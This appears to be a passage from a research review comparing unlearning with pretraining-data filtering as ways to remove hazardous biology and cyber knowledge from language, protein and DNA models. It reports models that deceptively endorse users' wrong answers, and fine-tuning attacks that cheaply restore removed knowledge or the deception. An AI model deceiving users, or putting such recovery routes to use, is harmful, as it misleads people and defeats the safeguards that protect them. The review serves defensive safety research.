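- **Teaching false facts.** A developer could train the model on documents full of false information about a dangerous subject. A model that can't tell the false facts from the true ones is almost as badly off as one that knows neither. The simplest version, which Deeb and Roger tried, did not work. Users might also receive the invented answers, outsiders could compile lists of them, and a company that lies to its models may find it harder to make them credible promises.
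- **Reversing memorisation.** Training can write a fact into the weights, so researchers who understood the process well enough might be able to run it backwards for chosen documents. Roger has no specific proposal here and expects it to depend on progress in interpretability, the study of how networks work internally.
- **Filtering the pretraining data.** The filter has to work on the first big training run, since experiments on small models only partly predict what a large one will be able to guess.

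Only the first two would count as unlearning. So a funder could agree with Roger about the goal and still spend most of the money on filters.

One odd result suggests that unlearning can remove facts from a model. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on randomly generated birthdays and then applied unlearning to them. After they corrected an error in the data, retraining on some of the birthdays no longer brought back the others. Roger suggests that facts added by fine-tuning are too easy to unlearn, so tests built on them, such as TOFU, may make unlearning methods look more effective than they are.

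Roger also says that some abilities cannot reasonably be unlearned this robustly, and that their range will grow as AI becomes more powerful. Removal might help when AI systems are already dangerous and very useful, but Roger does not expect it to reduce the risk of a takeover by radically superintelligent ones.

### Changing the minor components

If researchers keep making the same mistake, they need to identify it. Xiao and colleagues offer a diagnosis and a method based on it.

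Xiao and colleagues collected Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the forget set and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the activations vary most. A few directions, the dominant components, account for nearly all the variation, while each of the many minor components accounts for very little. The researchers think the dominant components carry features that many texts share, such as topic and grammar, and the minor ones carry details specific to particular texts.

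They then measured how much of unlearning's effect a relearning attack reverses in each direction $\mathbf{v}_k$:

$$R_k = \frac{u_k - r_k}{u_k - o_k}.$$

Here $o_k$, $u_k$ and $r_k$ measure how far the activations extend along $\mathbf{v}_k$ in the original model, after unlearning and after relearning. An $R_k$ of 1 means that the attack undid the change completely. Unlearning made most of its changes along the dominant components, where $R_k$ was often above 0.9. It changed the minor components little, and the attack reversed much less of that change.

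A simplified mathematical model, which treats the network as responding in proportion to small changes in its weights, predicts this pattern:

$$R_k \approx 1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T).$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations in that direction, $T$ is the number of attack steps, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose an attack has reversed 95% of the change along one direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it will have reversed only about 3%, and it would need a hundred times as many steps to reach 95%. Intuitively, the attacker's texts resemble the forget set in topic and grammar, so they all push the dominant components back the same way, while their effects on the minor components vary in direction and mostly cancel out.

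Minor component unlearning (MCU) tries to put the changes where they will last. Before computing the forget loss, it strips the dominant part out of the activations:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{minor}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v}_0)\,\mathbf{v}_0 - \dots - (\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v}_{K-1})\,\mathbf{v}_{K-1}.$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is a token's list of activations, and each product in brackets measures how far it extends along one direction. $\mathbf{v}_0$ is the direction of the average activation, the other directions are the top components, and the developer chooses $K$. The developer then applies an existing method to what remains. Xiao and colleagues combined MCU with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain blocks inside each layer away from their original values. They also added two earlier techniques. Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) filters the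 dominant directions out of each weight update, and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) steers training toward weights where small changes make little difference.

The attack was Deeb and Roger's test, which fine-tunes the model on four-fifths of the forget set and measures recovery on the remaining fifth. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in percent, measured as the average probability the model assigned to the right answer.

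| Method | WMDP cybersecurity, unlearned → attacked | WMDP biology, unlearned → attacked | MMLU, cybersecurity and biology runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6 | 64.0 | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 52.8, 45.5 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 → 53.9 | 28.0 → 48.7 | 49.3, 46.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 65.0, 64.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2 → 28.5 | 25.9 → 31.4 | 65.3, 64.9 |
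| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 64.7, 64.5 |

The last row is the best argument so far that the field is making progress. After the attack, the biology score stayed close to chance, and the model had lost almost none of its general ability. None of the twelve methods that Ataee and Triantafillou tested on the same model matched this result, though they used a different attack.

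MCU accounts for only part of the improvement. Adding it to plain RMU lowered the scores after attack by about a point. Most of the progress came from combining MLP Breaking with CIR, and on cybersecurity, adding SAM worked better than adding MCU. The diagnosis has some independent support. When Xiao and colleagues removed middle-ranked components instead of the top ones, the cybersecurity score after attack was 36.9%, and when they removed random directions it was 37.6%, compared with 31.6% for MCU. But the method is sensitive to details. Without the special treatment of the average direction, the biology score after attack rose to 35.4%, which is worse than leaving MCU out.

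One objection is that attackers adapt. Xiao and colleagues tested an attacker who has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce its activations. After this attack, the best MCU models scored only 28.7% on cybersecurity and 28.0% on biology. But on cybersecurity, the attack recovered less than the ordinary one did, even though it was supposed to be stronger, so a more effective attack is probably possible. Xiao and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, and none of their models had more than 9 billion parameters. Their question sets were also small. The biology set was a fifth of 144 questions, or about 29, so a few questions could noticeably shift the result.

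It is also unclear whether a good score on the retraining test means the hazardous information has been removed. In the formula for $R_k$, a small variance slows recovery but never makes it impossible. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that the attacker's updates along the minor components cancel out however long training lasts, but their attacker trained on only a few hundred short sentences. Roger has warned that a model could pass the test because it resists fine-tuning, with the information still in its weights. MCU is designed to produce that resistance, so its scores are better evidence of resistance to recovery than of removal.

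### Distilling the unlearned model into a new one

A more drastic approach is to discard the old weights. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's output probabilities. Companies already use it to make smaller models that are cheaper to run. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that it can also make unlearning much harder to undo.

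The starting point was an experiment on the limits of training a model's outputs. One small model was trained on English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on English alone. The aim was to make the first model forget Korean, so the oracle was an example of perfect forgetting. The bilingual model was then trained to copy the oracle until the two behaved almost identically on both Korean and English text. When both were fine-tuned on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A student with random starting weights, trained to copy the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. So a model can behave as if it had never known something while its weights still let it relearn that thing faster.

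This result counts against nearly every method that fine-tunes an existing model, but it also suggests a remedy. Lee and colleagues made a model unlearn Korean with a standard method, then trained a randomly initialised student to copy it. The student kept its English and, in some cases, relearned Korean almost as slowly as a model that had never seen it. They repeated the experiment with arithmetic, aiming to keep addition and subtraction while removing multiplication and division. The outcome depended on the teacher. In arithmetic, the unlearning method RMU had damaged addition and subtraction and left more of the multiplication and division, and students trained to copy RMU models were less robust to relearning.

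Training a student from nothing is expensive, so they also developed a compromise called UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. It partly scrambles the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The scrambled weights are

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ is the unlearned model's weights, $N$ is random noise, and $\beta$ sets the scale of the noise. With $\alpha$ at 0 nothing changes, and with both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at 1 the student starts afresh. A larger $\alpha$ destroys more of the old model, which makes relearning slower and the repair more expensive.

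At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much compute. That undermines the claim that unlearning costs far less than retraining. If the same fraction held for a $200 million pretraining run, UNDO would cost $120 million to $160 million. The methods that use little compute do so partly because they leave the old weights almost intact, which is also why attackers can reverse them so easily.

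The method still has two economic advantages. Lee and colleagues needed labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires classifying all of it. And a company that already planned to distil its model could unlearn first and get the extra robustness for little extra money. Adding unlearning to a planned distillation run seems to be its most promising practical use at present, and developers could test it now.

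The evidence comes from very small models, however. The language model had 0.1 billion parameters and the arithmetic model 0.3 billion. The attacks were fairly strong for models of that size, with up to 500 steps of fine-tuning and a search for the most damaging version of each attack. But Korean made up half of the language model's training data and is easy to tell apart from English, whereas hazardous biology is a tiny share of a real training set and has no clear boundary with ordinary biology.

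The results were weaker for hazardous knowledge. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B and tested it with WMDP questions. UNDO made the underlying unlearning methods more resistant to relearning, but MMLU accuracy fell by almost five points on average, and rival defences offered a similar trade-off. They could use only light noise, with $\alpha$ at 0.25. At 0.6, the value they had used for the smaller models, MMLU accuracy fell from 55% to 25%, which is no better than guessing. They attribute the weaker results to too little training, since they repaired the model with only 0.015% as much text as Google had used to pretrain it. That explanation is plausible but still a hypothesis, which a large company could test.

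Lee and colleagues attacked these models with seven kinds of fine-tuning because one kind can be misleading. RepNoise, a defence that adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material, held up better against some of the attacks than against one that slightly disturbed the weights before retraining. Lee and colleagues also note that TAR resisted most attacks in its developers' own tests, but that a few recovered the knowledge completely. Roger has similarly observed that each existing tamper-resistant method broke when somebody changed the way they fine-tuned the model. MCU and UNDO have each survived only attacks that their inventors chose. Given this record, a funder should expect some of their apparent resistance to disappear when other people attack them.

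### How far hardening has gone

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, measured how quickly resistance to relearning breaks down. They studied deceptive behaviour rather than hazardous facts, using two 32-billion-parameter models that often answer a question correctly when asked neutrally but endorse a user's wrong answer when told to please them. Each item in the forget set pairs the same question with and without this pressure, so that the model can unlearn the deception and keep the fact.

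The basic version of their method trains the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. The hardened version also simulates a fine-tuning attack at every step and trains the model to stay truthful after the attack. It uses about ten times as much compute per step. Tang and Khanna then retrained both versions on examples of deception, using questions from outside the unlearning data. The table shows the percentage of test questions on which an automatic check flagged the answer as deceptive. Before any unlearning, the rates were 71.1% for QwQ-32B and 63.1% for the other model, a version of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

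| Model | Version | Before attack | After 10 examples | After 25 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Basic | 1.1 | 78.8 | 83.2 |
| QwQ-32B | Hardened | 3.3 | 3.7 | 67.4 |
| R1-Distill-32B | Basic | 4.9 | 80.6 | 63.1 |
| R1-Distill-32B | Hardened | 7.8 | 9.7 | 33.0 |

Hardening clearly works against an attack with ten examples. With twenty-five, which would take an attacker perhaps an hour's more work, it largely failed on QwQ-32B but still partly protected the other model. That protection was also gone after fifty examples from the forget set. Changing one setting of the attack was enough to defeat hardening with only ten examples, raising the rates to 72.9% and 49.5%.

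The hardened models also became worse at following legitimate instructions. The hardened QwQ-32B scored 70.6% on adherence to harmless system instructions, compared with 89.4% for an unhardened one trained on the same examples, and it kept 2 out of 30 secrets when asked to, compared with 20. Tang and Khanna have a method that preserves these abilities, but it is as easy to reverse as the basic method, and they have not yet combined it with hardening.

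These figures may overstate how easily an attacker could recover hazardous knowledge. Tang and Khanna deliberately left the facts in place and removed only the habit of misreporting them, so an attacker had very little to restore. A method that actually deleted thousands of facts would leave the attacker more to restore. Still, theirs is one of the few studies that kept strengthening the attack until the defence failed, and MCU and UNDO need to be tested the same way.

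### What researchers think is missing

In their survey of the work that remains, Barez and colleagues call for tests of whether knowledge returns during long interactions, in unfamiliar settings and under deliberate attack. Checking whether a model can reproduce particular examples reveals little about any of these. They also want ways to predict an intervention's side effects. For instance, a model that has lost its detailed understanding of security flaws may stop recognising them in code it writes or reviews. Safety measures can also interfere with one another, and combining several may degrade a model more than any one would alone.

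Their most basic worry is that a model can rebuild a dangerous ability from harmless knowledge, which better resistance to relearning would not prevent.

In this survey, Barez and colleagues see unlearning as one component of a wider safety framework. They consider privacy its most viable application, because the developer knows exactly which data to remove. They recommend developing alternatives for controlling what a model can do. Given that advice, the projects most worth funding are probably independent attacks on the MLP Breaking and CIR combination in much larger models, and a trial of unlearning before a distillation run that a company already plans to do.

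## The case for filtering pretraining data

Supporters of filtering pretraining data argue that an attacker can revive knowledge that unlearning left in the weights, but would have to supply any knowledge that filtering kept out. In Hu and colleagues' test with invented authors, fine-tuning brought back the book title "Le Petit Sultan", which did not appear in the fine-tuning text. If the model had never been trained on text about the book, the attacker would have had to find out the title and train the model on it.

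The difference between restoring knowledge and teaching it from scratch matters more for a whole field than for one title. Training on ten biology papers from the retain set reversed most of RMU's effect, because the attacker only had to restore access to knowledge the model still had. Teaching a model a field from scratch should take texts that cover the field and much more training. But if a filter misses too many documents, the model will still learn the field from them, and an attacker who already has a good collection of texts may be able to teach it quickly.

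### The Deep Ignorance filter

The main public test of filtering pretraining data comes from O'Brien and colleagues at the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Their filter has two stages.

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 biology papers, the same collection that WMDP supplies as a forget set. A program then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and stayed in the training data without further checks.
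2. A small text classifier read the remaining 8% and estimated how likely each document was to contain the unwanted knowledge. Documents above a chosen threshold came out. O'Brien and colleagues had trained the classifier on 198,184 labelled documents, including general biology, so that it could tell a hazardous paper from a harmless one that used the same words.

The keyword search takes almost no computation per document, so the classifier has to process only a small part of the data. It used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

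O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens formed a final stage with more specialised and instructional text. The strong filter skipped the classifier and discarded everything the keyword search flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final one. The weak filter did the same in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed only 4.96%. Both filters therefore relied mainly on the keyword list, which is imprecise. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), the filter catches 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it removes is hazardous.

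A model can raise its WMDP score without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a second test of 1,076 questions, in which they showed the model each option separately and measured the probability the model assigned to it.

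On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but scores fell further with circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, the unlearning method that did best in Che and colleagues' comparison. O'Brien and colleagues found no damage to common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension or the parts of MMLU outside biology. However, they had stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP biology, so its score had less room to fall than those of the models in the unlearning studies, which started at 64% or more.

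### Trying to teach it back

The attack was much longer than any in the unlearning studies. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the WMDP biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and repeated this with four variants of the attack. Che and colleagues had undone leading unlearning methods in only 16 steps. The filtered models resisted throughout, and lasted more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking.

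The difference between filtering and circuit breaking was even clearer under harmless fine-tuning. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. This is the expected result if filtering keeps models from learning hazardous material, because fine-tuning on harmless text then has no suppressed knowledge to restore.

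One attack got further by altering the filtered models' activations as they ran. It raised their multiple-choice scores a surprising amount but had no such effect on the test without visible options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the models to guess well at multiple choice. They suggest combining filtering with circuit breaking, partly because filtered models can also use hazardous information pasted into the prompt.

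They concede that 10,000 steps is not much training. Anyone who can run 100 steps probably has the equipment and skill to run several thousand more. They expect finding good text on truly dangerous subjects, unlike the fairly harmless papers behind WMDP, to be harder, but nobody has measured how hard it is.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model false biology, rather than just leaving it ignorant, much as Roger has suggested. They had a language model rewrite the WMDP papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other changed the text drastically. They mixed these papers into the final stage of training. The resulting models were perhaps slightly slower to relearn, but they often scored higher on hazardous biology than models trained with filtering alone. This was unexpected, because false papers can't teach true facts. O'Brien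 and colleagues suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models guess, and that the documents didn't teach a coherent false belief because they were written one at a time. An earlier, simpler attempt by Deeb and Roger also failed.

### Weaker results from a narrower filter

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment at Anthropic. They used a classifier to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained pairs of models with and without it. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a reduction of 33%, because they count only the margin over guessing:

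$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33.$$

The filtered model kept two-thirds of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing, and its general scores did not drop significantly. Because the unfiltered model was barely better than guessing, the experiment is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a model that knows the subject well. Chen and colleagues left testing resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

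Chen and colleagues compared six kinds of classifier, and the most accurate was a large model given a written definition of harmful content. It was too expensive to run on everything, so they tried it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. With this check added, filtering no longer reduced WMDP scores, which instead rose slightly. Chen and colleagues think their accuracy test was misleading because it used documents written by language models, which differ from real training documents. If so, developers can judge each filter reliably only by pretraining a model on the filtered data and testing that model.

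Both groups filtered whole documents. If a news story about farming contains one sentence about a disease, the developer has to keep or discard the whole story. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, a closely related field. In one version, they left the medical tokens in the text, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, they replaced those tokens with a blank marker.

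Removing medical tokens damaged models' knowledge of biology less than removing whole documents did, for the same loss of medical knowledge. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on unfiltered data could predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model with 1/7,000 of the computation, and as well as the document-filtered model with about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two exams modeled on medical licensing tests. They did slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects.

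### Confining the knowledge to parts that can be deleted

A document that the filter misses does damage because ordinary training lets it change any of the model's weights. In gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, the developer reserves a small part of the network for a hazardous subject, tries to direct what the model learns about that subject into that part, and deletes it after training.

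Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking. They split the weights into a reserved part, $\theta_{\text{forget}}$, and everything else, $\theta_{\text{retain}}$. A training step normally changes every weight according to its gradient, which measures how the prediction loss $\mathcal{L}$ responds to that weight. For text that a classifier labels hazardous, the method replaces the gradient with

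$$\left(\nabla_{\theta_{\text{forget}}}\mathcal{L},\; 0\right),$$

so that only the reserved weights learn from it. For some of the text that the classifier is confident is harmless, the method sets $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ to zero while the model reads, which trains the rest of the network to manage without the reserved part. Everything else gets ordinary training. At the end, the developer sets $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ to zero for good.

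The method is attractive because it tolerates labelling mistakes. Once the reserved part of the model has become good at a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes that part too. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. The leak also shrank as the models grew, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

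They then removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The method gave a better trade-off between lost biology and retained general knowledge than two data filters did, but it made training about 5% to 6% less efficient. The resulting model resisted fine-tuning as well as the one trained with the stricter filter.

A developer may want to remove several subjects independently. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built a method called GRAM for this. GRAM adds a set of small modules to each layer, one for each hazardous subject. The layer's output is

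$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ is what enters the layer, $E_1$ is the general-purpose part and the other $E_i$ are the modules. Each $m_i$ is 1 if the developer has switched that part on and 0 otherwise. Text about virology trains the virology module every time, and the general weights only some of the time. With four modules, one training run yields a model that the developer can configure in 16 ways. Filtering would take 16 runs.

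Roland and colleagues used a method called GRAM to train an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module removed the subject about as well as filtering it out of the training data did, and GRAM continued to do about as well as filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of the same research, says the company has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so.

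The attack in these tests was mild, using about half a million tokens of fine-tuning, while O'Brien and colleagues had used about 600 times as many. Roland and colleagues expect a bigger attack to recover some of the knowledge, as it would from filtered models. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, they also let hazardous text update the general weights half the time, so a longer attack might recover more knowledge from those weights than the short one did.

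These methods combine features of filtering and unlearning. The developer deletes knowledge from a finished model, as in unlearning, but has to choose the subject before pretraining starts, as in filtering. The methods would not help a company that discovers a new hazard after training ends, but they do let a developer have both a model with the knowledge and one without it.

### How much more robust filtering is

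Several groups have now attacked filtered and unlearned models in the same way. All found the filtered models harder to restore, but the margins varied widely.

| Comparison | Knowledge removed | Model size | Fine-tuning needed, compared with unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, document filtering | Biology related to weapons | 6.9 billion | More than 10 times as much |
| Shilov and colleagues, document filtering | Biology in Wikipedia | 254 million | About 7 times |
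| Rathi and Radford, document filtering | Medicine | 1.8 billion | 1.5 times |
| Rathi and Radford, token removal | Medicine | 1.8 billion | 13 times |

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, and the others compared it with RMU. The third row weakens the case for filtering, because a 1.5-fold advantage would hardly justify retraining a model. Medicine is a much larger subject than weapons-related biology, and medical facts appear in documents on many other topics, so a document filter may have missed more of them. That would fit the much better result for token removal. It would also mean that the strength of filtering depends on how easily the subject can be separated from the rest of the training data, which nobody has tested for most hazards.

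None of these comparisons includes newer unlearning methods, such as the combination of MLP Breaking and CIR, or UNDO, which rivalled perfect filtering in very small models. The evidence shows that filtering beats unlearning methods from 2024, but it is still unclear whether it beats those from 2026.

### Facts and skills

Companies already filter pretraining data to some degree. In documentation quoted by Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pretraining data for its open-weight model. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that the large companies could afford this research but disclose very little about their pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mention filtering had explained precisely what they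 removed or how they judged the result.

Most of the experiments on text models removed knowledge of biology or medicine. Cyberattack capabilities may be harder to filter out, because hacking depends more on skill than on particular facts.

A model can't deduce which mutations appeared in a particular virology experiment, so it can report them only if its training data included the paper or something based on it. But breaking into a computer takes programming, knowledge of networks, and persistent trial and error. A model can learn much of this from ordinary software engineering data, which a developer could hardly remove without ruining the product. On this view, filtering should work well on facts that few documents contain and poorly on skills that a model can learn from harmless data.

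This is conjecture, since none of these experiments tested whether a filtered model could still hack. Roland and colleagues came closest with their cybersecurity module, but they measured how well the model predicted the text of cybersecurity research papers, and a model could become much worse at that while remaining a capable hacker.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge from a small set of documents but does little against tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests, which a model can show without special knowledge. Other researchers have filtered toxic text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate.

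If filtering works better on facts than on skills, a funder worried mainly about biological weapons has more reason to back it than one worried mainly about cyberattacks. But the biology tests so far cover textbook-style knowledge, and planning an experiment or working out why one failed may depend more on skill, as hacking does, than on recalling facts.

### Models of proteins and DNA

The strongest evidence against filtering comes from models trained on biological sequences instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to fill in missing ones, much as other models learn to predict words. Developers usually release these models openly, and their standard safeguard is to filter viral sequences out of the training data.

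*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) is the most careful study of this safeguard. The researchers, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, trained models of a common design, ESM-2, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some models on all the data. For others, they removed anything from just the proteins of human-infecting viruses to all viral proteins and their close relatives.

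Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their predictions of other proteins almost unchanged. It also had a greater effect in larger models. One test measured how well the models' rankings of mutations by effect agreed with laboratory measurements, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. From the smallest model to the largest, agreement on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, the two gains were practically the same.

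The effect varied by virus family, though. On the mutation test, filtering lowered the largest model's score by 0.342 for retroviruses but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. The unfiltered models had been best at retroviruses, so their scores had the most room to fall there. A developer who looked only at the average would have overestimated the protection against several other families.

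Fine-tuning on the removed families then restored nearly all of the lost performance at every model size. Larger models cost more to fine-tune, but even the largest took at most 20 hours on a single H100 chip, for under $80. Recovery slightly worsened the model's predictions for non-viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data.

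Fine-tuning on permitted data also helped a little. After training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, the largest filtered model closed 63% of the original gap on viral mutations. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so the filtered one stayed behind. In Deep Ignorance, by contrast, harmless fine-tuning changed nothing. The comparison is not quite fair, because Deep Ignorance used Wikipedia text unrelated to biology, while the protein measurements trained the model on the task being tested.

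The evidence from DNA models is more mixed. Evo 2 is an open-weight model whose developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants, from its training data. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned it on the genomes of 110 human-infecting viruses and tested it on 12 others. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of options the model is choosing between. DNA has four letters, so random guessing scores 4. Evo 2 scored 3.83 before fine-tuning and 3.55 afterwards. A control version fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria scored 3.73, and the difference between the two fine-tuned versions was not statistically significant.

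Black and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned model could predict which mutations would help the virus behind COVID-19 escape antibodies. It scored 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a specialised tool scored 0.8. So fine-tuning recovered only a little ability, and no one can tell what fraction of the lost ability that was because, as Maiwald and colleagues point out, there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with.

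Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found larger effects using a set of tests called BioRiskEval. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on some species of virus and tested it on a related species they had held back. When that species belonged to the same genus as the training species, under an hour of fine-tuning on one chip let the model predict it as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training. When they held back a whole genus, much longer fine-tuning improved the model's predictions modestly in one case and not significantly in the other. About 29 hours of fine-tuning raised the agreement between the model's predictions of mutation effects and laboratory data from 0.034 to 0.164.

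They also trained a simple probe to predict the effects of mutations from the unchanged model's activations. The probe did about as well as an ESM-2 model that had seen viral data. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, take this to mean that the dangerous knowledge was never truly gone. That seems too strong, because the probe's own training on several thousand measurements of viral mutations also supplied viral knowledge. Evo 2's activations may only supply a good general description of genes, which it could have learned from other organisms. An attacker benefits either way, but only stored viral knowledge would show that the filter had failed to keep the data out. Their summary also cautions that agreement of around 0.2 is far too low for reliable misuse.

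### Do sequence models really recover more easily?

Put side by side, these studies seem to show that filtering holds in text models and fails in biological ones. The numbers support this less than the conclusions do. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six arithmetic operations per weight per token. By that rule, the attack that Deep Ignorance withstood used

$$6 \times 6.9\times10^{9} \times 3.05\times10^{8} \approx 1.3\times10^{19}$$

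operations. Maiwald and colleagues needed between $1.4\times10^{19}$ and $2.4\times10^{19}$ to restore their largest protein model fully. The attack that led one group to call filtering resistant was thus about as big as the attack that led the other to call it fragile. Maiwald and colleagues themselves think that the Deep Ignorance safeguard would cost under $100 to reverse, if the attacker had a suitable dataset.

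O'Brien and colleagues find that filtering lasts longer than unlearning, while Maiwald and colleagues find that a person with modest means could still undo it. Both findings can be right because the two groups measure filtering against different standards.

Evo 2's rapid recovery on closely related species looks easier than any recovery in the text experiments. No study has tested why, so the following explanations are conjecture.

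The most plausible explanation is that related viruses share much of their sequence. Fine-tuning on one species therefore comes close to fine-tuning on a related one, whereas training on one virology paper doesn't give a model the findings of another. The steep fall in recovery between species and genera fits this explanation, as does Maiwald and colleagues' finding that removing some viral families had little effect on the others.

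Data availability may also matter. Public databases hold viral sequences in a standard format, ready for training, while an attacker who wants to teach a language model about weapons has to find, judge and clean documents that nobody has already collected. This difference would make sequence models easier to attack in practice even if they learned no faster.

The gap in recovery speed may also come more from the tests than from the models. Predictions of the next letter in a genome improve smoothly with a little training, while a question with one right answer may show no progress until the model has learned the fact. If so, a finer measurement would show earlier recovery in text models too. Researchers could check this with little effort using the Deep Ignorance models, which are public.

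For biological models, filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them, much as GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes. GovAI adds that fine-tuning such a model has historically taken time and skill. AI agents now do much of this kind of software work, so the delay is probably getting shorter.

### What else the filter removes

The most serious practical objection to filtering is that dangerous knowledge is hard to separate from useful knowledge. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, has explained why the company decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Removing only text directly about weapons had a fairly small effect on what the models could do. Broader filtering gave mixed results, and would probably have worked only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became far less useful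 to scientists. Anthropic preferred classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers, because it can update them quickly.

This account deserves some weight, because few people outside the large companies have tried filtering on strong models. But Wei gave no figures, and Kyle O'Brien, the first author of Deep Ignorance, replied with questions that anyone reporting such a failure should be able to answer. He asked how much neighbouring knowledge the models lost for each reduction in dangerous ability, whether the filter was a simple word list or something more careful, and whether Anthropic replaced what it removed with harmless biology or fine-tuned on safe material afterwards to repair the damage. He also asked whether the tests resembled exams or experts designed them around practical tasks, and whether Anthropic ran these experiments on large models or extrapolated from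 simpler ones.

The question about replacement may be the most important. O'Brien reports that in his project, replacing the filtered text with extra general biology prevented most of the harm to benign knowledge. His models scored close to chance on WMDP but kept most of their score on MMLU biology, which suggests that a model can have college-level biology knowledge without the hazardous part. But these tests used exam questions, and the models had 7 billion parameters. Wei is concerned about scientists who want help with real research from a far more capable system, and O'Brien's results don't contradict that concern.

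Some entanglement would remain even with perfect labels. Roland and colleagues filtered single topics out of a collection of children's stories in which every story was labeled by topic. A model that had never seen stories about deadlines still predicted them as well as an ordinary model that was 65% of the way through training. It had learned most of what it needed from stories about other topics. Children's stories are an extreme case, but the same must hold to some extent for virology papers, which are mostly ordinary English and ordinary biology.

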